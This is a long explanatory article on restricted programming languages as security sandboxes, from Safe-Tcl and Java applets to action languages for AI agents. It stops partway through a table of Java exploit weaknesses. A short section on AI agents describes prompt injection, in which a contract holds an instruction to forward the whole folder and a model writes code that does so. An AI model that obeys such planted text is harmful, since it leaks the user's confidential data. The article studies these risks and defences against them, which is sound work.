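# Restricted programming languages as sandboxes, from Safe-Tcl and Java applets to action languages for AI agents

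## What a language sandbox restricts

A language sandbox restricts an untrusted program by limiting what its programming language can express. The untrusted program is called the guest, and the system that runs it is called the host. The host owns the files, network connection and data that the guest might damage or steal. Most programming languages let a program open any file or contact any server that its user could. A sandboxed language omits those operations or offers them only in a form the host has chosen. Programmers have built such languages since the early 1990s, first for programs sent across networks, then for code inside web pages and operating systems, and in 2025 and 2026 for AI agents.

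Most computer users run strangers' programs all day, because opening a web page usually means running the code that came with it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a policy of running such code "without any indication of trust" and relying on containment. Software companies also build their products out of other people's code. In *Object-capability security for JavaScript applications* (2022), Van Cutsem quotes a 2018 estimate from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, that the average modern web application contains over 1,000 modules and that 97% of its code comes from npm. The application's developer is unlikely to have read that code.

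*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives another, older reason. It considers a customer who wants to run someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can tell from wrong answers that the program works badly, but will generally see no sign if it secretly passes the data to whoever owns the program.

In a modern version of Lampson's problem, a guest must read a folder of contracts, write one summary file, and send nothing anywhere else. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through a task of this kind, in which the contracts are classified. The host must grant only the rights to read the folder and write the file. Stopping the guest from sending the text elsewhere is harder than it looks, because the host must control what happens to the text after the guest has legitimately read it.

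### Hardware walls and language walls

The operating system usually confines a program, with help from the processor. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the basic mechanism in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). While a program runs, the processor stores the lowest memory address the program may use and the number of locations beyond that, and checks every memory reference against those limits. Only one privileged program, the supervisor (today's kernel), can change the limits, and other programs can enter the supervisor only at planned points. A process is a running program confined in this way. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own share of the processor, memory, storage and data streams. A container, a later invention, is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a private view of files and network. All three can confine a program written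 in any language, because they act on its machine code and its requests to the kernel.

A language sandbox relies on the compiler or interpreter to confine a guest program. The guest can share a process and even memory with its host, because the language gives it no way to form a reference to anything it hasn't been given. Permissions can also be much finer than an operating system's, which normally apply to a whole process. A language can give one function access to a single file and the next function none. However, a mistake in the compiler or interpreter may remove this protection completely. Language and operating-system sandboxes work well together, and Chrome uses both by running the engine that executes a page's code inside a separate operating-system sandbox.

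### Computation limits and effect limits

A language can place two independent kinds of limits on a guest. Computation limits restrict which calculations it can express, for instance by banning loops that might never end, and effect limits restrict what it can do to the outside world.

JavaScript shows how far apart these are. It is a general-purpose language, able to express any calculation that a computer can carry out given enough time and memory. Yet the standard that the committee TC39 maintains for the language contains "no provisions" for reading outside data or for output. Everything of that sort comes from the host, such as a browser or a server. Consider a host that supplies nothing:

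```
let total = 0;
for (let n = 1; n <= 1000000; n++) total += n;   // works
openFile("contracts/acme.txt");                  // fails: no such name
```

The guest can add up a million numbers, factor large integers or play chess. But it cannot open a file, because the host has not supplied a function for that and the guest cannot create one by calculation. If the host defines `openFile`, the same three lines will read the contract.

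Conversely, a language with no loops or arithmetic, whose one command deletes a folder, has very strict computation limits but is still dangerous. Computation limits are useful because they keep a guest program from occupying the processor forever, which effect limits alone do not prevent, and because they make programs easier to analyse in advance.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

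WASI is a standard interface that connects programs in WebAssembly, a low-level code format for browsers and servers, to their hosts. Its *Security* page explains that on Linux and Windows a process inherits its user's broad permissions and can reach whatever the user can reach, unless someone adds a further sandbox. This power, which any code has merely by running, is called ambient authority. With it, the contract summariser could also read the user's e-mail and upload it. A WebAssembly program under WASI starts with no outside access and cannot read files unless it receives a file interface.

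Ambient authority also causes trouble when no program involved is malicious. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so it had a licence to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

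Hardy's colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Each new permission in the rules opened holes in programs that had been secure, and restrictions broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

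### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no such reference to give, so the compiler would never have to check whether a file name is legitimate. Van Cutsem traces the idea to a 1966 paper on operating systems by Dennis and Van Horn, which gave each computation a list of capabilities, each pointing to an object and stating the permitted actions.

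Unix has had something close to this for decades. A process refers to an open file by a number called a file descriptor. According to *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, a process cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a descriptor; it must inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process. In the slides' fix for Hardy's compiler, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

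In a programming language, the natural capability is a reference to an object. Code in an object-capability language can affect only the objects it has references to. Van Cutsem lists what this requires. The language must be memory-safe, so that a guest cannot turn a number into a reference. Objects must be able to keep their own references private. Code must not get authority from global access, such as a right to import any module by name. Sharing a reference must be the only way to pass on authority. E, from 1997, was an early language of this type. For the contract task, the host would call something like `summarise(contracts, summaryFile)`, where the first reference allows only reading the folder and the second allows only writing the file.

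Capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary permission lists, even though both can be read from the same table of who may do what, one by row and the other by column. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) by modelling both approaches in a small programming language.

Capabilities make it easier to follow the principle of least privilege: a program should have only the rights its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for it. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and if someone does misuse a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Van Cutsem illustrates the principle with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp in.txt out.txt` receives two names, and so needs the power to open files by name. With `cat < in.txt > out.txt`, the command shell opens both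 files first and gives `cat` the open files, and `cat` could do its work with no other rights at all. (On a standard Unix system it has them anyway.)

Every sandbox also depends on a trusted base, which is all the code that must be correct for the sandbox to contain the guest. For a language sandbox, this usually includes the compiler or interpreter, the runtime system and every library function that gives a guest access to anything outside the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for keeping such code as small and simple as possible, because ordinary use does not reveal its errors. Users notice a broken print function on the first day, but a missing permission check can go unnoticed for years because honest users never try what it should block, and finding it takes line-by-line inspection. A large standard library is therefore a liability in a sandbox, even though it is convenient for the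 guest.

### Where the data goes afterwards

A guest with one reference to the contracts and one to the summary file has no direct way to send anything, but Lampson showed that indirect ways remain. A service that retains memory between calls can store the data and return it when the service's owner next calls. It can also hide information in the bill it issues, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program observes. Lampson called this last method a covert channel. Total isolation would prevent all of these leaks, but Lampson judged it impractical and suggested that a customer might accept a cap on how much can leak.

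A more common difficulty arises when the job changes slightly, for example when the guest must also look up each company's registered address online. It then needs a network capability, and a guest that can both read the contracts and contact a server can publish them. Odersky and colleagues make the same objection to approving an agent's steps one at a time, because an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in a later one.

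Here the host needs information-flow control, which restricts where data may go after a program has read it, in addition to rules on who may read it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information". Their example is a taxpayer who shows income records to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a mailing-list firm. They found few computer systems that attempted this kind of control. One, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything a program read and labeled its output with the highest level it had read. That is safe but crude, because a harmless sentence is labeled secret if the program that wrote it had opened a secret file.

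A policy specifies which effects or data flows a guest is allowed. For the contract task, the policy could allow contract text to flow into the summary file and nowhere else.

### Why a sound checker rejects safe programs

Ideally the host would inspect each guest before running it, accept every program that obeys the policy and reject every program that does not. For a general-purpose language no such checker can exist. Suppose someone had one for the rule "never sends anything". Take any program P that only calculates, and build a new program:

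```
run P
send(contracts)
```

This program sends the contracts if and only if P halts. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether P halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for all programs. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. In *Static Program Analysis* (2024), Møller and Schwartzbach conclude that automated reasoning about software must generally involve approximation.

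For security, the approximation has to err towards rejection. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example. No checker can enforce "the program eventually stops" exactly, but one can enforce "the program stops within 100 steps" by trying every input the program could read in that time. This checker rejects every program that could run forever, but also rejects those that would stop after more than 100 steps.

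The host can instead monitor the guest as it runs and intervene before a forbidden act. Hamlen and colleagues show that such a monitor can enforce rules that no advance check can, including a ban on writing to a particular part of a disk. However, monitoring usually slows the guest and may stop it partway through a job that someone then has to undo. Monitoring also works poorly for rules about information flow. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and the guest must behave as it would if the file were absent. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it would have to determine what the guest would have done without the file. Altering the guest so that its directory listings omit the file does enforce the rule, and requires no judgement about the guest's behaviour.

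Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) gives two practical responses to Rice's theorem, conservative approximation and restricted systems. Language designers can use the second. If the language has no unbounded loops, questions about halting become answerable. If it has no `send`, no guest can send anything directly, so the checker does not have to work out whether one will. But the guest that had to look up company addresses cannot do its job in that language. Every sandbox for a general-purpose language has some drawback, whether it rejects safe programs, checks them as they run, or removes operations that some guests need.

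### AI agents as guests

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software tools. The model writes a request, such as "open this file", and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task is done. In many newer agents, the model writes a short program that calls several tools instead of a single request. This step is called a code action, and the language the agent must write it in is the action language.

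A code action is untrusted code in the old sense, and often no person reads it before it runs. Odersky and colleagues list several ways it can go wrong: the model may be misaligned, invent facts, or make an error. The model may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. One of the contracts could contain an instruction to forward the whole folder, and the model might then write a program that does so.

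Two common defences are lists of permitted commands and requests for the user's approval. Odersky and colleagues find the lists too coarse to account for context, and note that users tire of the requests and stop reading them. Their proposal treats the model as a possible attacker and does not try to prevent it from being misled by what it reads. Instead, the compiler must reject any program that would send the contracts to a forbidden destination.

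## Safe-Tcl and the first mobile agents, 1993 to 1998

Some of the earliest language sandboxes were built for e-mail. Nathaniel Borenstein, a co-author of the MIME standard for multimedia mail, wanted messages to carry programs that would run when the recipient opened them. He called this active mail. A message could conduct a survey or take an order, choosing each question based on the previous answer. In *EMail With A Mind of Its Own*, Borenstein wrote that people should be able to open a message from a "mortal enemy" without coming to harm. A message written in an ordinary programming language could delete the recipient's files, mail confidential papers elsewhere or forge mail in the recipient's name.

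Borenstein's earlier language ATOMICMAIL had met the requirement by leaving out the harmful operations and adding weaker replacements. For example, a program could present the user with a multiple-choice question on any type of computer. This made the language less powerful, because the most dangerous operations tend to be the most general, and replacing them with narrow ones rules out applications the designers did not foresee. Adding an operation to ATOMICMAIL meant recompiling the interpreter and then persuading everyone on the network to install it.

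### Telescript's travelling agents

The software company General Magic wanted programs to travel for a different reason. Its Telescript language was for mobile agents, which are programs that move from one computer to another while they run. These agents did not use AI models. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, explains the attraction with a user who wants to delete old files from a server. If the user's computer directs the work, it exchanges two messages with the server to list the files and two more for each deletion, or 2(n+1) messages to delete n files. A mobile agent needs one message to carry it to the server, where it picks out the old files itself. The saving mattered on slow telephone and wireless links. White also saw a commercial advantage, because a service like America Online would not install a customer's software on its servers but might admit a visiting agent whose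 powers it could limit.

A Telescript agent travels by executing the instruction `go`. The system packages the agent's program and its current data, sends both to the destination, and resumes the program there at the next instruction. In White's main example, a shopping agent travels to a warehouse's computer, checks the price of a product, waits for the price to fall to the level its client wants, and returns home.

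Every agent carries the verified identity of the person or organisation it represents, which it can neither hide nor falsify. It also carries a permit that lists the restricted instructions it may execute and limits its time, memory and computation. The system destroys an agent that exceeds its quota. The agent's owner, the place it visits and the operator of that part of the network can each issue a permit, and the agent can do only what all three allow. White's shopping agent restricts itself to 90% of its allowance so that it has enough left to return. The warehouse gives the agent a read-only reference to its catalogue, so the agent cannot change prices. This is close to a capability, although the warehouse checks whom the agent represents to decide which kind of reference to give it.

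Telescript limited both an agent's computation and its effects, but these limits did not protect the agent from its host. Levy and Ousterhout (1995), in *Safe Tcl*, call such protection fundamentally impossible because the host controls the interpreter that runs the agent. White's agent, for example, carries the price its client hopes for into the seller's computer. Levy and Ousterhout could only suggest that agents avoid "bad neighborhoods" by visiting certified hosts, or carry insurance. Telescript also depended on an electronic marketplace of places for agents to visit, which White conceded in 1996 did not yet exist.

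### Twin interpreters

Borenstein and Marshall Rose released Safe-Tcl in December 1993. They built it on Tcl, a scripting language that John Ousterhout had designed at Berkeley for embedding in larger applications. A Tcl script works by calling named commands, and each interpreter has its own table of them. One process can hold several interpreters with different tables, so a host can limit a script by controlling which commands its interpreter contains.

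Safe-Tcl runs two interpreters. The trusted one has every Tcl command and runs the host's own code, while the untrusted one runs the incoming message and has no commands that open files or start other programs. A later version came from Sun Microsystems, which Ousterhout joined in 1994. Its manual page, *Safe Tcl*, lists twelve commands missing from the untrusted interpreter, among them `open`, `exec` (run a program) and `socket` (open a network connection). Sun's version hides these commands instead of deleting them, so the host can still invoke one inside the untrusted interpreter, which is useful when the result has to end up there.

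Without these commands a guest can do little more than calculate, so the host adds aliases. An alias is a command in the guest's interpreter that causes a different command to run in the trusted interpreter. Ousterhout, in *Evaluating Untrusted Scripts*, a set of slides from 1993, takes the example of sending mail:

1. The guest calls `sendmsg` with an address and a text.
2. The guest's interpreter works out the values of both arguments.
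3. The trusted interpreter runs the host's procedure `checksend` on the finished values.
4. If `checksend` approves, it sends the message, and the guest receives the result. Otherwise the guest receives an error.

Ousterhout and Borenstein both compare this to an operating system, where an ordinary program must go through the kernel to access the disk. The functions a WebAssembly program imports from its host are a later form of the same mechanism.

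Borenstein and Rose's version of Safe-Tcl could run only one untrusted interpreter at a time. At Sun, Levy and Ousterhout extended it to run any number, so a host could run untrusted programs, or guests, that needed protection from each other. The host could also create aliases between two guests. A guest could run guests of its own but could not give them commands it lacked itself.

### An alias for one folder

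Gritzalis, Aggelis and Spinellis (1998), in *Architectures for Secure Portable Executable Content*, mention an alias that gives a guest access to a few files in one directory. For the contract task from the previous section, the host's code might look like this:

```
proc ReadContract {name} {
    if {![regexp {^[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.txt$} $name]} {
        error "not a contract name"
    }
    set f [open [file join /home/ann/contracts $name] r]
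    set text [read $f]
    close $f
    return $text
}
interp create -safe guest
interp alias guest readContract {} ReadContract
```

The last two lines create an untrusted interpreter called `guest` and give it the alias. The guest can now call `readContract acme.txt` and receive the text. If it passes `../mail/inbox.txt` instead, the name fails to match the pattern in the second line, which allows no slashes, and is rejected. A second alias, `writeSummary`, would accept only the text and always write it to the same file.

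All the checking code is in the trusted interpreter, where the guest cannot change it. But this code runs with all of the host's rights, on arguments that an attacker may have chosen, so a careless alias is a confused deputy. In his slides, Ousterhout warns above all against evaluating an argument as a Tcl script, since that would run the guest's code with full rights. Smaller mistakes are easy to make, and the procedure above contains one. If the guest asks for a contract that does not exist, the procedure fails with Tcl's standard error message, which includes the full path of the folder and so reveals the user's name and where the contracts are. According to Tcl's *safe* manual page for version 9.0.4, the built-in aliases avoid this by giving the guest only a generic error and a token for each directory, which the trusted interpreter translates into the real path.

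Ousterhout concluded that such procedures were hard to write and certify, though a powerful system would need many of them. In his slides, he proposed that a central authority write and digitally sign new ones so that anyone could install them safely. Borenstein and Rose's interpreter could already download extensions from a file server the user trusted, so adding a command no longer required a new interpreter, but someone still had to write the command carefully.

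The trusted base also includes extensions written in C. Developers can declare their extensions safe for untrusted interpreters, and some did so wrongly. The Tcl wiki's *Safe Interps* page lists two such extensions. The threading package could give a guest access to a trusted interpreter until its developers fixed it. Another extension let a guest connect to any MySQL database the host's machine could reach.

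### Commands divided along the wrong line

Tcl's `file` command caused a problem that recurs in later sandboxes. It covers everything to do with file names. Some of its operations only manipulate text, such as finding the extension of `acme.txt`, while others inspect the disk. Grouping operations by topic helps programmers find them, but a host needs them grouped by the authority they require. Allowing `file` would let an untrusted script explore the disk, but hiding it would break scripts that only need to split a file name.

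Tcl's web page on Safe-Tcl describes a solution in which the host hides the whole `file` command and replaces it with an alias of the same name. The alias allows four operations that manipulate file names and returns an error for all others. Any operation later added to `file` is therefore forbidden unless the host's author decides to allow it. Tcl 9.0.4 still handles `file` this way, with seven permitted operations. The page advises against putting such checks in each command's C code, because they would be scattered through the interpreter and hard to review.

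Sun's browser plug-in, which ran Tcl programs inside web pages, had the same difficulty with its graphics commands. Drawing an image is harmless, but the image command also accepted a file name, so the plug-in required programs to supply the image data directly. It removed menus, as well as commands that a guest program could use to open windows anywhere on the screen or capture all keyboard and mouse input.

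In *WebWiseTclTk*, Lavana and Brglez (1998) describe how these restrictions made it hard to put REUBEN, their tool for managing chip-design experiments, on the web. REUBEN needed menus, several windows and a library of scripts that loaded on demand. Every user's machine would have needed a special policy to run it as written, so they instead rebuilt the missing commands from permitted ones. Their "windows" were frames inside the guest's own area of the page, and their version of the input-capturing command affected only those frames. They replaced the bell, which a hostile guest could have sounded endlessly, with a brief change of background colour. Their toolkit ran Tcl's standard graphics demonstrations under a policy that the plug-in enabled by default. The plug-in had therefore forbidden more than safety required, since windows and menus confined to the guest's own area did no harm.

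### Two safe policies can make an unsafe one

Sun's version of Safe-Tcl grouped aliases into named security policies. A guest starts with almost no access to the outside. It can request a policy by name and, if the host refuses, request another. Once the host grants one, the guest keeps that policy until it exits and cannot obtain another.

The rule guards against the leak that arose when the contract summariser also needed the network. The *Safe Tcl* manual page notes that a policy for reading files discloses nothing by itself, but becomes unsafe once the guest can also use one that allows network connections. Using the two policies one after the other is just as unsafe, because the guest can keep the text in a variable while it switches between them.

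The manual page also describes a subtler attack. A policy might install three aliases and then fail because a server does not answer. If the aliases remain, the guest can request a different policy and use them together with its new commands. A hostile guest could cause the failure on purpose, so each policy must remove every trace of itself when its installation fails.

The one-policy rule is a crude substitute for information-flow control. It stops a guest from combining powers in a way that no policy author has examined, but it does not track the contract text. A guest that legitimately needs both the contracts and a company register on the web must wait for someone to write a policy that covers both and prevents the leak. The rule also works only if guests cannot pool their powers. In Borenstein and Rose's original version, any Safe-Tcl program could read what another had stored, because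 the host could not determine whether two messages belonged to the same application. With such shared storage, one guest could save the contracts for another to send.

Even the plug-in's developers misjudged how two permissions would combine. Three of its standard policies, Home, Inside and Outside, limited which web addresses a guest could reach. According to Tcl's plug-in documentation, the developers later moved communication with JavaScript into a separate policy, because a guest could use the page's JavaScript to get around any such limit.

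Safe-Tcl did much less to limit a script's use of processor time and memory. The plug-in set no limit on either, and its developers knew of commands that could crash the interpreter. The Tcl 9 manual still describes a guest script that ties up the machine as a lesser problem than one that damages or steals data, and includes no guarantee that such a script will be stopped.

### Why mail and the web went elsewhere

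Active mail was of little use unless most recipients had software that could run the programs in it, and no sandbox could solve that problem. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Enabled mail* (1993), one participant called Safe-Tcl "a pretty huge sledgehammer" for votes, surveys and simple forms, which were most of what people wanted active mail to do. Another replied that Tcl was small, portable and easy to build into existing mail programs. But Tcl's graphics toolkit, Tk, then worked only on Unix, so recipients on Windows or a Macintosh would have seen questions in plain text. Safe-Tcl's first release had no way to verify a sender, so a host could not safely give a colleague's message more rights than a stranger's.

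Safe-Tcl had another chance on the web. In August 1994 Borenstein recommended it on a web developers' mailing list, where people were discussing whether web forms should have a scripting language. Sun had hired Ousterhout that May to turn Tcl into a universal scripting language for the Internet. Ousterhout recalls in *History of Tcl* that Sun released Java shortly after he arrived and that it became hugely popular. Sun could not promote two languages at once, and Ousterhout himself concluded that Java offered the company more. Levy (1996) announced version 1.0 of the Tcl plug-in in October 1996. Users had to download it separately and install it in Netscape Navigator or Internet Explorer, so a web author who chose Tcl would have lost any visitors who had not done so.

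Security probably had little to do with this outcome. Java won, but its first applets were also barred from the user's files and other sensitive resources, so web authors could not avoid such limits by choosing it. Gritzalis and colleagues compared the two systems in 1998 and expected the choice between them to depend more on the type of application than on security. They credited Java with greater speed and richer libraries, and Safe-Tcl with a simpler security model whose policies were easier to analyse. Ousterhout's account also suggests that the market mattered. In Alhajaji's *A brief interview with Tcl creator John Ousterhout* (2023), he says that Netscape's founders approached him in 1994 about joining them, and that if he had accepted, Tcl might well have become the browser language instead of JavaScript. As Tcl's creator he is not a neutral judge of that, although he doubts that Tcl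 would have been the better choice.

The sandbox did make Tcl less attractive, because under the default policies a guest could do little beyond display things. Anything more ambitious required either work by each host or the kind of ingenuity that Lavana and Brglez showed. These restrictions mattered less than they might have because Tcl did not come with the browser, and most potential users never got far enough to encounter them.

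Tcl itself became more popular in these years. Downloads from Sun rose from 2,000 a week at the end of 1995 to more than 10,000 a week in early 1998, mostly because programmers wanted an easy way to build graphical programs or a command language for their own applications. Tcl later became the standard scripting language of chip-design software. Tcl 9 still includes safe interpreters and aliases, which developers can use in their own applications without waiting for every mail program or browser to adopt Tcl.

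## Java applets and the Security Manager, 1995 to 2026

Java had an advantage over Tcl because it came with the browser. Sun released Java in mid-1995 as part of its own browser, HotJava, and Netscape soon licensed it for version 2.0 of Navigator, the market leader. A web page could now contain an applet, a small Java program that the browser downloaded and ran inside the page. Publishers wanted chat, animation and other features that HTML could not provide. In 1996 the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's promised that users would get these features without downloading "helper apps or plug-ins". Sun conceded in *HotJava: The Security Story* that importing and running code from the network was "an open invitation to security problems", and responded with several layers of defence.

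### Verifier, class loader and Security Manager

A Java compiler translates a program into bytecode, a set of instructions for an imaginary computer. The browser runs these instructions with a program called the Java virtual machine, so the same applet works on any type of real computer. But the browser receives only the bytecode and cannot verify that a trustworthy compiler produced it. An attacker can write bytecode by hand and bypass the compiler's checks, so the browser must run its own.

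The bytecode verifier does much of the type checking before the applet runs. It goes through the instructions without executing them and records the type of each value the program would hold at each point, such as a number or a reference to an object. If an instruction would use a number as a reference, the verifier rejects the applet. Where two paths through the program meet, for instance after an `if`, the records from both paths must be compatible.

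Java can make some checks only while the program runs. It treats an array of apples as an array of fruit, so a program may pass that array to a method that tries to put a pear in it. The virtual machine therefore checks each such operation as it happens. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) pointed out in *Java Security* that security therefore depends on more than the verifier.

The class loader finds the code for each class that an applet uses, where a class is a unit of Java code that defines one kind of object. The loader keeps a separate set of class names for each source of code. It is meant to search Java's built-in library first, so that an applet cannot replace a library class with its own version. It also records where each class came from, so that later checks can distinguish downloaded code from code on the user's disk.

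The verifier and class loader keep an applet from corrupting the virtual machine. The Security Manager, an object that contains the host's policy, controls which files and servers the applet may use. Java's library calls the Security Manager before carrying out a sensitive operation. The standard version refused every such operation, so each browser had to supply its own.

Suppose an applet for the contract task tries to open `acme.txt`:

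1. The class loader fetches the applet's bytecode and tags it as downloaded.
2. The verifier accepts the bytecode, because trying to open a file breaks no rule about types.
3. The applet creates a `FileInputStream`, the library's object for reading files. The class loader finds this name in the built-in library and supplies the genuine class.
4. Before contacting the operating system, the library runs a check, which follows a pattern given in OpenJDK's documentation of the Security Manager:

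```
SecurityManager security = System.getSecurityManager();
if (security != null) {
    security.checkRead("acme.txt");
}
```

5. The Security Manager examines the chain of method calls in progress and finds a downloaded class in it. It raises a `SecurityException`, an error that abandons the operation, and the file stays closed.

A program installed on the user's own disk could run the same code successfully, because the chain would contain no downloaded class.

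Safe-Tcl removed the `open` command from the guest's interpreter. Java left the file-opening class within the guest's reach and put a check inside it. This made mistakes more dangerous, because a forgotten check in a Java library class let the operation go ahead, whereas a forgotten alias in a Safe-Tcl host only left the guest without a command. The approach was manageable at first because the library was small. Java 1.0 had only eight library packages, according to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal that began the Security Manager's removal.

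### What applets could not do

Netscape's applets had no access to files, and its policy allowed them to contact only the server they came from. An applet could not have summarised contracts on the user's disk. The same limits also blocked much simpler tasks. *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges* (1996) gives the example of a game that needs a file for its high scores. Dean and colleagues considered more demanding applets. One for video conferencing needs the camera and microphone, which someone could also use to listen in on the user. Another, for a project that borrows idle computers for a large calculation, needs to keep running after the user has left the page, when the user may no longer know about it.

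HotJava was more permissive and could ask the user to approve access to a file. Dean and colleagues expected many users to tire of these questions and either turn off the security or click "Okay" without reading. They suggested a trusted "File Save" window in which the user picks a file and the applet receives an open handle to that file alone. The handle is a capability, and the user grants it by picking the file, which saving requires anyway.

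### The Princeton findings

The three Princeton researchers found many kinds of flaws in HotJava and Netscape. HotJava kept some of its network settings in variables that any applet could change. Netscape allowed an applet to contact only the server it came from, but enforced this rule partly with address information that an attacker could supply. Applets could stop or slow down other applets. They could also occupy the processor or fill the memory, which Sun regarded as a low-priority problem. As with Safe-Tcl, the designers had concentrated on effect limits and set almost no computation limits.

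The most serious flaws came from differences between the Java language and its bytecode. Three security-critical library classes relied on a language rule about how programs must set up new objects, which the compiler enforced but the bytecode verifier did not. As a result, hand-written bytecode could defeat the type system. This left the Security Manager unprotected, because it was an object in the same virtual machine as the applet.

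Dean and colleagues compared the Security Manager with a reference monitor, a component that must check every access, resist tampering and be simple enough to verify. They found it weak on all three points, because programmers had to remember to call it, flaws in the type system exposed its private variables, and Java had no formal definition against which to verify it. Neither Sun nor Netscape had written a formal policy, so it was unclear what a correct browser should refuse.

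The trusted base was also large and scattered. It included the verifier, the interpreter and the security-related parts of the library. In HotJava, it also included much of the browser, because Sun had written the browser in Java and applets could reach any part that its programmers had accidentally left public. Netscape exposed less of itself to applets, but it was written in a language without memory safety, so it was at risk of memory errors.

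Sun and Netscape soon patched several of the individual flaws, but the design was harder to repair. Even a small mistake could defeat a design of this kind. Dean and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to make a secure subset of Fortran, which failed completely because its developers had misjudged a single type of jump instruction.

### Signed applets and ActiveX

Java 1.1 let a digitally signed applet run outside the sandbox, with the same rights as a local program, if the user trusted the signer. The signature showed who had published the applet and that nobody had altered it since. *An Introduction to Java 2 Security*, a section of McGraw and Felten's book *Securing Java*, calls this a "black-and-white trust model much like ActiveX". ActiveX, Microsoft's system for running downloaded components in web pages, relied on signatures and had no sandbox, whereas Java still confined unsigned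 code.

A signature identifies a program's publisher but does not limit what the program can do, whether through malice or error. The high-score game's developer had to request access to everything or do without the file. Java 1.1 made full access riskier by letting trusted code connect to databases, call programs on other machines and use reflection (the ability of a program to inspect and manipulate its own parts). In *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (1997), Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues objected that mobile-code systems generally held every program to one restrictive policy. Netscape planned to give applets individual privileges in Navigator 4.0, so that a game could save its scores without being able to read a bank statement.

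### Permissions and stack inspection in Java 1.2

Sun's answer was a complete redesign for Java 1.2, in 1998. Gong, Mueller and colleagues, in *Going Beyond the Sandbox*, describe its two main ideas, a configurable policy and the protection domain. A protection domain is a group of classes with the same permissions. The virtual machine assigns each class to a domain according to its code source, meaning the location it came from and whoever signed it. The policy for the contract task could be a short text file:

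```
grant codeBase "file:/apps/summariser.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/home/ann/contracts/*", "read";
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/home/ann/summary.txt", "write";
};
```

This lets the program in `summariser.jar` read the files in one folder and write one other file. A Java user or administrator could state these permissions in two lines, whereas in Safe-Tcl the host's author had to write and check a procedure for each one. Java users and administrators could also apply the same rules to local programs and applets.

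Libraries often have more rights than the programs that call them. Even when permissions are attached to code, a program may be able to use a library's rights to do something the program itself isn't allowed to do. This is called the confused deputy problem, and Java 1.2 dealt with it through stack inspection. The virtual machine keeps a stack of frames, one for each method call in progress. Before a sensitive operation, the Security Manager checks the frames from newest to oldest and approves the operation only if the code in every frame has the required permission.

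Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, the later proposal that disabled the Security Manager, mention a case in which this rule is too strict. A guest with no right to read files wants to know the local time, so it calls the library method `LocalDateTime.now()`. To work out the answer, the library must read a file of time zones that comes with Java. In simplified form, the stack at the moment of the check has three frames:

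| Frame | Code | May read the time-zone file? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (newest) | the library's file-opening code | Yes |
| 2 | `LocalDateTime.now()` | Yes |
| 1 (oldest) | the guest | No |

The Security Manager approves frames 3 and 2, but refuses the operation when it reaches the guest in frame 1. The operation gets only the permissions that all three frames share, P1 ∩ P2 ∩ P3, where P1, P2 and P3 are the frames' permission sets. The guest's set doesn't include the right to read files, so the intersection doesn't either.

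The library's author can prevent this by putting the file access inside a call to `doPrivileged`. The inspection then checks frame 3 and frame 2, and stops there because frame 2 made the call. The available rights are P2 ∩ P3, which include the time-zone file, so the guest gets the time without gaining a general right to read files. A guest cannot use `doPrivileged` to gain rights it lacks, because the inspection always includes the frame that made the call. If frame 1 had called it, the Security Manager would still have checked frame 1 and refused access.

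This lets a program specify whose authority it is using, which Hardy's compiler at Tymshare could not do. If the compiler were a Java library called by a user's program, it would write its statistics inside `doPrivileged` and the user's debugging output outside it. If a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the inspection would reach the user's frame and block the write. But the compiler's author would have to choose correctly for each write. If the author put both inside `doPrivileged`, the user could overwrite the billing data again.

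Stack inspection also considers only calls still in progress, so it misses a guest's method that has already returned, perhaps after supplying the name of a file to open. Researchers proposed remedies, including a system by Abadi and Fournet that also considers code that has finished running. Stack inspection does not control information flow either.

*New Security Mechanisms in Sun's Java 2*, another section of *Securing Java*, notes that Netscape and Microsoft also each had a version of stack inspection. Microsoft's .NET platform later used the same principle in a feature called code access security.

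### How attackers got out

By 2016 Java was installed on billions of devices, and its sandbox relied on more than a dozen separate mechanisms. For *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The flaws with official identifiers dated from 2003 to 2013. After the researchers removed duplicates and exploits they could not get to work, 61 remained. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two made the system unavailable.

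The researchers identified nine recurring weaknesses. Most exploits combined several of them:

| Weakness | Exploits (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Use of internal library classes that should be off limits | 32 |
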